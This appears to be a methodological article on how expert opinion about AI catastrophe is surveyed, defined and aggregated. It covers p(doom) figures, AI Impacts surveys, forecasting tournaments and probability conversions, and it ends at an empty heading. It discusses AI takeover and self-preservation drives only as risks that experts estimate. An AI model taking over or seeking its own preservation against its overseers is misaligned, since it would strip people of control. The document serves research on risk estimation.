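# Collecting and Coding Expert Opinion on AI Catastrophe: Common Errors and Structured Alternatives

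## Kinds of evidence about expert opinion on AI catastrophe

Expert opinion on AI catastrophe consists of judgments by AI researchers, forecasters and other specialists about whether advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. Journalists, campaigners and policy papers draw on these judgments when they write that "researchers put the risk of extinction at 5 percent". They rely on opinion because the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so data on past events cannot supply their probability, as Seth Baum points out in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a note from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI).

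Engineers can also assess accidents that have not happened yet, such as reactor failures, by breaking them into smaller failures, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that this method transfers badly to AI because it needs a list of failure modes drawn up in advance, and nobody can write that list for a general-purpose system working in an open-ended environment. They also find no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. Models still depend on opinion, since someone has to choose the inputs. Two analyses of the risk that influenza research could start a pandemic used the same simple model, but their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

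That last example comes from Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), whose *Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* is the standard review of ways to quantify threats to humanity's survival. They gathered 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, from asteroids to nuclear war. Every source on AI relied at least partly on somebody's subjective opinion, without direct reference to a specific model, data or analytical argument. So the quality of a claim about AI catastrophe depends heavily on how someone obtained the opinions behind it. Elicitation means obtaining a judgment, usually a probability, from a person by a set procedure, and much of the evidence in circulation involved no such procedure.

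### Five kinds of source

The least systematic kind of evidence is a list of quotations. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) contains a typical example, a table of risk assessments that puts a philosopher's probabilities of extinction, an open letter, a survey median and a passage from the AI company Anthropic in the same column. A quotation shows what one person chose to say in public on one occasion. The compiler picks both the person and the sentence, and leaves out people who have said nothing memorable.

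P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to a terrible outcome. In September 2026, for example, a senior Anthropic researcher put his above 10 percent for the next decade. Lists of these figures are less exact than they look, because the definition of doom varies by speaker and often by whoever copies the list. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) takes its figures from Wikipedia, including 50 percent for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and presents them as estimates of extinction from losing control of a superintelligent system. Yet its own footnote gives Wikipedia's much broader definition, which covers "existentially catastrophic outcomes" as a result of AI. Such figures still spread widely. Beard and colleagues observe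 that people seem more willing to accept the single judgment of a known individual than a collective judgment that includes it.

A signed statement measures assent to a text that somebody else wrote. The best-known example is a single sentence published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and signed by hundreds of experts and public figures. It called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Neither statement contains a probability. People who sign the same text may also emphasise different things, as the comments on *Pacing the Frontier* show. John Schulman signed to help establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Dawn Song wrote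 about AI agents that can already find and exploit software flaws. Laura Weidinger began with the conditional claim that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, its introduction should be intentional.

Questionnaire surveys put the same question to many people, including people who would never have volunteered a view. The largest body of survey evidence on extinction comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers. A survey measures how answers are distributed among the people who replied, which no list can do. Surveys don't have to ask for a probability. One survey catalogued in AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) asked AI safety and governance researchers only which catastrophe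 scenarios they found most likely, and drew 75 replies.

Structured panels and tournaments add steps between the question and the final answer. Participants may see one another's reasons, revise their estimates over several rounds, or have their estimates weighted by their tested accuracy. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and others ran a 2022 tournament in which forecasters made predictions and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3.9 percent chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, according to press figures quoted by AI Impacts. Panels can also rank risks instead of estimating their probability. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which 272 specialists from 37 countries prioritised AI risks and considered who should be responsible for addressing them.

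Writers can go wrong when they combine these kinds of evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a treaty and claims a "broad consensus" on the threat. Within two paragraphs it cites the 2023 statement, a 20 percent figure from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a survey result, a range of 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, and warnings without numbers from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The survey result is conditional on someone building AI that outperforms humans at every task. Bengio's figure is for things turning out "catastrophic", and the Anthropic range is for something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". All of this is evidence of concern among prominent people, but it doesn't show a consensus on any one proposition because they were not answering the same question.

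### Belief, accuracy and policy

A reader who sees the 5 percent figure may want to know what researchers think, how large the risk is, or whether researchers would support slowing down. A survey median is direct evidence only of what researchers think.

AI Impacts relies on this distinction to defend its work. In its *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that researchers' guesses matter "even where they are probably not a reliable forecast". The median answer among thousands of researchers is 5 percent, which contradicts the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. If that assumption were true, the public would have a strong reason to relax. This argument depends only on what researchers believe, so it would hold even if every individual number were badly wrong.

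Grace also argues that policy always relies on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever makes the decision. This argument needs more support than her other one because it claims that the forecasts are more accurate than the alternative, which the survey cannot establish. Grace concedes much of this. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and wants readers to treat them as rough estimates.

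One of her own findings illustrates the difference between the two questions. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. This helps show what experts believe, because it means that a committed minority did not produce the result. But it gives less reason to trust the estimate's accuracy, since some respondents could not remember ever having thought about the subject.

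Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, disputes the claim that the survey shows what researchers believe. He was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them take an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some require respondents to assume that someone will eventually build machines able to outperform people at everything. If the questions partly create the concern that the survey reports, that undermines Grace's defence, and conceding that forecasts are unreliable does not answer the objection.

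The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that "our survey suggests not". The team asked over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worries them most about AI, and it values the answers as a record of how researchers see the risks, not as predictions. A researcher can put 5 percent on extinction and still name misinformation as the bigger worry, so this result need not contradict the 2023 AI Impacts survey. In that survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of those optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

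Support for a policy also depends on values and on beliefs about what the policy would achieve. Someone can put the risk at 10 percent and oppose a pause because she expects less careful developers to ignore it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the national security experts it surveyed see the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above their tolerance for continuing to pursue global AI leadership. Nobody can infer a probability from that answer, because it fits both a person who sees a 1 percent risk and would accept only 0.1 percent and a person who sees a 20 percent risk and would accept 20. Direct questions about policy are better evidence of policy support. Tech Brew (2025) reports that about four in ten researchers in the UCL survey said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 percent said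 it should. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

### What a probability means here

A probability is commonly read as either a frequency or a degree of belief. A one-in-six chance of rolling a four, read as a frequency, means that about a sixth of many rolls come up four. A researcher who gives catastrophe 20 percent is stating a degree of belief, and finds it as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of five. Figures for AI catastrophe are all degrees of belief. Shendruk objects that p(doom) takes on the authority of a scientific measurement without any data behind it. She is right that nobody measured it, but a degree of belief can still be better or worse supported. Beard and colleagues point out that anyone who states one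 should also give the reasons for it, so that others can challenge them, yet most published p(doom) lists leave the reasons out.

The median and the mean each summarize many such beliefs in one number. The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. If five researchers say 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 15.6 percent. A mean far above the median is a sign that a minority with very high answers is pulling the mean up. One version of the 2023 extinction question produced a similar gap, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among 1,321 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with those from a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. That audience answered a similar question with a median of about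 50 percent and a mean of 50.5 percent.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70 percent chance of rain. Assessing calibration therefore requires many forecasts.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Suppose one expert gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 1 percent, another gives it 20 percent, and humanity survives. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. The first expert scores 0.0001 and the second 0.04. Survival is only weak evidence for the first expert's estimate, even though that score looks much better, because both experts thought survival far more likely than extinction.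 They gave it probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80, so someone who began evenly split between the two estimates should now favour the lower one by only about 55 to 45.

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. An expert who gave a probability of zero will therefore score best in every future where forecasts are scored, whatever the true risk was. Financial incentives fail for the same reason. Beard and colleagues describe a question about human extinction on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which had to ask users to answer "in good faith" because the question could never pay out. Permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives without control over its future, would leave people able to score forecasts, but they could never confirm that the loss of control was permanent.

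Researchers can instead test experts on shorter-term forecasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, checked a group's forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and found the median forecast mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. Three-quarters of the same group had also put the probability of extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI above 10 percent. The group's accuracy is some reason to take its views on the pace of progress seriously, but it is unclear how much it supports those probability estimates. Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to establish how success at short-term prediction relates to success at long-term prediction. Even superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, did markedly worse on questions more than twelve months ahead.

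Because the answers cannot be checked, only the procedure that produced them can be judged. Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. Five of the ten rely on combining or recording opinions.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual opinion | Low/Medium | Very low | High | Low |
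| Surveys that average opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting people by past accuracy or similar | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Training, questioning or deliberation to improve answers | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

These ratings are informal, and are themselves expert opinions. Still, the pattern is plausible. The methods that are easiest for researchers are the most common, and the deliberative methods score better on everything except ease of use. The review singled out AI as a field where structured methods should replace loose surveys. It also noted that no superforecasters had yet tried to predict human extinction, though some have since done so in the 2022 tournament.

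A reader can judge the procedure by going through the decisions that produced a claim. The decisions behind "researchers put the risk of extinction at 5 percent", and behind claims that rest on public remarks, are roughly as follows.

1. What is the outcome? AI Impacts asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the headline kept one word of that.
2. Who counts as an expert, and who is missing? The 2023 figures come from the 15 percent of invited authors who replied.
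3. What is the exact question, and in what form do people answer? AI Impacts used three wordings, with medians of 5 or 10 percent.
4. Which public statements belong in the collection, and how much of their context?
5. What did a speaker mean by "likely", or by a number tossed out in an interview?
6. Which category does each statement go into, and would a second reader choose the same one?
7. How do the answers become one figure, and what is the headline? From the same 1,321 replies an editor could print 5 percent or 16.

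## Defining the catastrophe being asked about

An estimate of AI catastrophe has four parts: the outcome, its cause, the period in which it must happen, and any conditions the forecaster assumes, such as "given that someone builds human-level AI" or "if nobody adopts new safeguards". An operationalization defines these parts exactly, so that researchers can ask about or code a loose idea like "AI catastrophe". When a question leaves a part open, respondents fill it in themselves, possibly in different ways.

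The familiar 5 percent comes from a question that defined both the outcome and the cause broadly. Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", without setting a deadline or a condition. The outcome combines two different events, because humanity survives disempowerment. A researcher who puts extinction at 5 percent and disempowerment at zero gives the same answer as one who puts them at 1 percent and 4 percent. The cause could be a system that escapes control, a war fought with AI weapons or a pathogen that terrorists design with AI's help.

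Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained to Scientific American that the survey named no mechanism for extinction and was unclear about what the hypothetical AI could do or when. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers are concerned. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it leaves those details undefined.

Two other random groups in the same survey got more specific versions of the question. One version named a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and its median answer was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the broader version. Any catastrophe that fits the narrower description also fits the broader one, so no consistent person could give the narrower one a higher probability. Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Chance is an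 unlikely explanation, because the means also differed (19.4 and 16.2 percent, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors) and the medians in the 2022 round were also 10 and 5. Wording probably explains some of the difference. Whatever the reason, the 10 percent is not the share of the risk that comes from losing control.

The other group saw the original question with "within the next 100 years" added. The median answer was still 5 percent, and the mean was 14.4 percent. Most respondents may already have had about a century in mind, or they may have paid little attention to the time frame.

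### Definitions in the main studies

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) defined its outcomes by how many people die or survive. Extinction meant that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humanity, about 800 million people, die within five years. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, according to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

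The MIT-led expert panel used a much lower threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilizational scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

A fourth definition comes from a two-question survey sent in 2021 to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, 44 of whom replied. It asked how likely the value of the future was to end up "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

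| Study | Outcome | Cause | Period | Condition | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, main wording | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Future AI advances | None | None | Median 5% |
| Same survey, control wording | Same | Human inability to control advanced AI | None | None | Median 10% |
| Same survey, century wording | Same | Future AI advances | 100 years | None | Median 5% |
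| Same survey, long-run impact | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Machines that outperform people at every task | "In the long run" | Such machines exist at some point | Median 5% |
| XPT, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI | By 2100 | None | Median 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) |
| XPT, catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI | By 2100 | None | Median 2.13% (superforecasters), 12% (AI experts) |
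| Saeri and colleagues, business as usual | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | Each of 24 AI risks, taken separately | Late 2025 to late 2030 | No additional AI-specific safeguards | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| Same study, with mitigations | Same | Same | Same | Pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards | Mean above 10% for 5 of the 24 |
| 2021 survey | Future far less valuable than it could have been | AI not doing what its deployers intended | None | None | Median 30% |

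Probability estimates can depend heavily on the threshold for catastrophe. For the period to 2030, the XPT's AI experts gave catastrophe a median probability of 0.35 percent. The MIT-led panel gave a mean of 21.5 percent to catastrophic harm from a single risk, AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues cite their more lenient threshold as a reason for the difference. It can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups consisted of different people answering about three years apart, and one figure is a median and the other a mean. But presenting both numbers as estimates of "AI catastrophe by 2030" would suggest a sixty-fold disagreement that may mostly reflect different definitions of catastrophe.

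The panel's definition also groups harms that may not be equally bad. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. A financial loss alone can meet the threshold, so a headline about "a 21.5 percent chance of a million deaths" would be wrong, because nobody knows how much of the figure comes from deaths.

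The XPT's extinction threshold, by contrast, is so strict that it excludes most of what people fear. Some teams argued that even a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down every remote community. One team estimated that uncontacted tribes include about ten thousand people, twice the threshold. A forecaster who found that argument convincing could expect the end of civilization and still put the probability of extinction close to zero. Disempowerment without mass death wouldn't count under either of the tournament's definitions.

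The 2021 question avoids both difficulties by asking about value, but its respondents struggled to interpret it. One wrote that a "drastically less" valuable future could mean either a wonderful future that might have been even better or the destruction of the world, and tried to give an answer between the two. Another answered 50 percent but added that the figure would be closer to 15 percent on the most plausible narrow reading.

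### One person with several correct numbers

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on making AI systems act in humans' interests. In 2023 he told a podcast that there was "something like a 10-20% chance of AI takeover". He also put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at "maybe" up to 50/50. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put the 50 percent in its headline. Christiano then published a breakdown of his views, partly because he had seen people misinterpret the podcast figures.

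| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| AI takes over, including systems that earlier AI builds | 22% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. His 46 percent is the sum of 22 percent for takeover, 9 percent for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15 percent for failures that involve neither, such as a permanent dystopia. An editor could truthfully report 11, 15, 20, 22 or 46 percent as his probability of a terrible outcome. None of these is his probability of extinction, because he defined "most humans" as more than half.

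A reader pointed out that Christiano's 11 percent seemed to cover only the first ten years after powerful AI, while his 22 percent for takeover had no stated time limit, so dividing 11 by 22 would not quite give the chance that a takeover kills most people. Christiano answered that almost all of his takeover probability fell within those ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two. He had already warned that he might say 33 percent one day and 66 the next.

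Even readers of a single forum can disagree about whether a bloodless takeover counts as "doom". A small poll on an effective altruism forum asked readers to choose the mildest scenario they would still call doom, on a scale running from mass suffering to greater inequality in a richer world. About 80 percent of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment, though they were self-selected and too few to generalise from. The definition can also change one person's estimate. Assuming that someone builds human-level AI, the poll's organiser gave 15 percent to a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 60 percent to disempowerment without one. The organiser's p(doom) is therefore 15 or 75 percent, depending on whether disempowerment counts.

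### What can be converted

Analysts often want to put figures like these on a common scale. Sometimes they can, but usually they end up with a range or need an extra assumption.

Outcomes are nested when one is a special case of the other. Extinction is a special case of mass death, so it can't be more likely. The XPT's AI experts gave catastrophe a 12 percent chance, which implies only that their figure for extinction was between 0 and 12 percent. The median was 3 percent. Where the figure falls in that range depends on what people think happens once a disaster begins. In an older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which Hadshar lists for comparison, the figure was 5 percent both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people and for it causing extinction. Those respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

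Many outcomes overlap without being nested. The probability that at least one of two events happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Christiano estimated a 22 percent chance of takeover and a 20 percent chance of mass death. From those two figures alone, the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 22 percent, if mass death happened only with a takeover, to 42 percent, if the two never happened together. He also estimated an 11 percent chance of both, so the chance of at least one is 31 percent.

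The MIT-led study has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose 18 risks each have a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm. The chance that at least one does so is about 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks are independent, but only 10 percent if they always occur together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for this probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated, so they warn readers not to infer that experts think at least one catastrophe is likely. Their categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

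#### Conditional estimates

Converting a conditional estimate into an unconditional one requires the probability of the condition, C:

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe if C) + P(not C) × P(catastrophe if not C)

Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 20 percent chance if human-level AI arrives this century, and zero otherwise. Her unconditional estimate is 18 percent if she thinks human-level AI is 90 percent likely to arrive this century, and 6 percent if she thinks it is 30 percent likely. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate, which Hadshar sets out, is a chain of such conditions. He gave a 65 percent chance that advanced AI systems of the relevant kind would become feasible by 2070, 80 percent that there would be strong incentives to deploy them, 40 percent that safe versions would be much harder to build, and 65 percent that some deployed systems would then seek power with very damaging results.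 The product is about 14 percent, so quoting only the final 65 percent would overstate his estimate nearly fivefold.

Question writers can easily change the outcome by accident when they add a condition. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. Their median was 1 percent. Without that assumption, the same people's median for extinction from AI had been 0.225 percent, and Hadshar concludes that the condition more than quadrupled their forecasts. But the later question was about "human extinction" from any cause, and the superforecasters' median for that by 2100 was already 1 percent in the main tournament. Respondents may well have taken the later question to be about AI. If they took it literally, assuming AGI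 may have made little or no difference to their forecasts.

The 2023 survey has a similar puzzle. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will exist, and to divide 100 percent among five kinds of long-run impact. In the 2022 round, according to AI Impacts, the options ran from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Assuming that such machines exist ought to raise the probability of disaster, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. Yet respondents gave that option a mean of only 9 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the main extinction question, which didn't assume such machines. Some respondents may expect weaker AI to cause extinction, or may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad. Having to divide 100 percent among five categories may also lead people to leave less for the worst one.

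Conditions about safeguards are harder to handle because people imagine different safeguards. In the MIT-led study, the estimated probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 percent when experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared a specific budget would anchor the answers, and they accept that experts may have had different policies in mind. Christiano's estimate of 15 percent for a takeover by systems that humans build allowed for the efforts he expected people to make. He thought it would be more like 50 percent with no effort, though he found it unclear what "no effort" would mean.

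#### Different periods

A longer period can't have a lower probability than a shorter one that it contains. Going further requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. If the probability is p per decade and stays the same for every decade that humanity survives, the probability over T years is

1 − (1 − p)^(T/10)

At 10 percent per decade, this gives about 54 percent over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. (Multiplying 10 percent by 7.4 gives 74 percent, which is too high because a catastrophe that ends humanity can happen only once.) The formula can't provide a 2100 estimate for the Anthropic researcher who gave more than 10 percent for the next decade, because he gave no estimate for later decades. If he thinks the danger lies in the transition to very powerful AI and will largely pass once people have got through it, his figure for 2100 could be barely higher than his figure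 for the decade. Christiano similarly concentrates takeover risk in the ten years after powerful AI.

The XPT forecasts show how badly a constant rate can fit.

| Median probability of extinction from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Extending the superforecasters' 2030 figure at a constant rate would give about 0.001 percent by 2100, which is nearly 400 times too low. Doing the same for the AI experts would give about 0.2 percent, which is 15 times too low. The two groups also disagree about when the danger is greatest. The experts' medians imply that the yearly risk is about 30 percent lower after 2050 than in the previous two decades, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it is more than four times as high. These are medians at three dates and may not match any individual's view,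 but no single conversion rule would fit both groups.

### Whether to give up p(doom)

Some people who worry about AI risk want to stop using the term p(doom), mainly because it looks precise, so people don't notice when they mean different things by it. One critic describes meeting people who think AI might kill 99.999 percent of humanity but keep a few thousand alive for science, and who therefore put their p(doom) near zero. Other people use the term for existential risk as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, which includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. On that definition, a future in which people live comfortably in the solar system while AI takes the rest of the reachable universe could count as a catastrophe. Someone could then consistently give 20 percent to doom and more than 90 percent to an existential catastrophe.

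Critics also object that a single p(doom) figure doesn't show what the speaker expects people to do about the risk. Two people might both give 5 percent, one because she thinks advanced AI is harmless and the other because he thinks racing ahead would be deadly but is confident that governments will step in. They would probably vote for opposite policies. And if a company's leader announces that doom is likely because rivals will never slow down, the forecast may itself discourage those rivals from slowing down.

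Defenders of p(doom) reply that people can say what they mean by doom when they ask or answer the question. They add that the alternatives are no clearer, since "I'm worried about AI" could mean almost anything. The host of a debate series on the subject finds p(doom) useful for locating a guest's position. In one debate the two sides gave more than 90 percent and less than 0.1 percent, and he thought this gap explained most of their disagreement about policy. A forecast can also include people's own choices, and for nearly everyone the effect of those choices is tiny.

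The defenders are right about conversation, where a listener can ask what "doom" means and by when. A gap between 0.1 and 90 percent is unlikely to come only from definitions, though a gap between 10 and 40 easily could, as Christiano's figures show. But defining the outcome isn't enough to answer the objection about hidden expectations. The two people at 5 percent could agree on what doom means, and only asking them what happens without government action would show how their views differ.

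The reply also works only if people quote the definition along with the number. Christiano's original sentence included the words "shortly after you have AI systems that are human level," but the headline gave only 50 percent. Someone who collects such figures from headlines or lists can't ask the speaker to clarify. If the original source doesn't specify the outcome, cause, period and conditions, the figure is still evidence that the speaker is worried, but it shouldn't be averaged with anyone else's.

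## Deciding who counts as an expert and who is missing

Three surveys used similar questions about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent among published AI researchers, 25 percent among guests at a conference on existential risk, and about 50 percent among people waiting for a book talk at Harvard. Timing and wording explain part of the gap, but the choice of respondents probably explains more.

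A researcher first compiles a sampling frame, the list of people from whom respondents are drawn. Some people on the list then reply and others don't. If the two groups differ in opinion, the survey results have nonresponse bias.

### Four criteria for expertise

The "experts" in a survey could be people who publish machine-learning research, work on AI safety, know the arguments about catastrophic risk, or have a record of accurate forecasts. Few people meet all four criteria.

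Publication is the easiest criterion to apply, because anyone can check a list of conference authors. Nobody gets onto that list by holding a particular view about extinction. Grace and colleagues argue that these researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses, but concede that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces that shape its future. Surveys that use this criterion can also get different answers. A 2019 survey of authors from two leading conferences, with 524 replies from 2,652 invitations, found a median of 2 percent for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, while AI Impacts found 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

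People who work on AI safety have thought about the question for much longer. But many of them chose the work because they already considered the risk serious, so a high average among them is unsurprising. Career choice may also lower the average among people who build AI, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* points out. Someone who expects the technology to end in disaster has a reason not to join the field.

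Testing whether people know the arguments seems fairer than judging expertise by their job. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured how many AI experts would pass such a test. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 replies. Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from safety research and four from machine learning, and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

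About 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the tendency of AI systems with different goals to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. (Twenty-one percent knew it well or fairly well, which Field's abstract misreports as the share who "had heard of" it.) A third had never heard of the AI alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably, or knew only the name. The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than other respondents about some standard machine-learning concepts.

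Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23) or that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI (−0.30). Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in answers, and it could arise because worried people read the literature. Only ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the study. Their familiarity and concern were both high, so they alone may have produced much of the correlation.

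Two of Field's other results also count against the explanation. Participants' views barely changed after they read a short passage, which in most cases warned about advanced technology. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but it should remove ignorance more easily than any other obstacle. Also, 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation, so some people evidently accept the idea without knowing its name. Testing whether people know the terms therefore partly measures whether they belong to the community that coined them.

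A forecasting record is the only one of the four criteria that tests accuracy. Grace and colleagues themselves cite research in which subject-matter experts forecast poorly. The choice of criterion greatly affects the estimate. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was about an eighth of the AI experts' 3 percent. Specialists in nuclear and biological risk gave a median of 2 percent, and 15 generalists who study existential risk gave 4.75 percent. These groups were small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the AI experts' median ran from 0.49 to 10 percent, so the order of the three expert groups could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters, however, earned their record on questions with much shorter horizons.

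Who counts as an expert depends on the claim. Someone who wants to report what AI researchers believe should sample people who publish AI research, whether or not they know the word "convergence". No single group has all the knowledge needed to estimate the risk itself, so for that purpose it is better to include several groups and report their answers separately, as the tournament did.

### How AI Impacts recruited its respondents

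For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Names collected | about 21,800 |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 |
| Working addresses | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
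| Finished | about 2,650 |

The response rate was 15 percent (2,778 of 18,459). To test whether payment would raise it, the team offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, each a twentieth of the list. The paid group replied substantially more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. It also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The questions took about 16 minutes to answer.

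The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, because the team did not want people's opinions about risk to affect whether they took part. Recipients could still have guessed that risk was involved, because the emails named some of the researchers and their institutions and linked to earlier rounds, which had received a lot of publicity.

Grace defends the response rate by comparing it with those of other surveys. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26 percent, but its estimate for invitation lists as long as this one was only about 10 percent, and the UCL-led survey of AI researchers got 4 percent. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did a competent job, but not that the answers are representative, because a survey's response rate doesn't determine how biased its results are.

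AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, but its results do not seem to have appeared. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked forum users for newer results than the 2023 figures, and Grace replied that July that the 2024 results should be out soon. She also promised them "soon" in her methodology FAQ of October 2025, and that wording was still there in June 2026. The 5 percent figure therefore still reflects opinions from October 2023.

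### People the list left out

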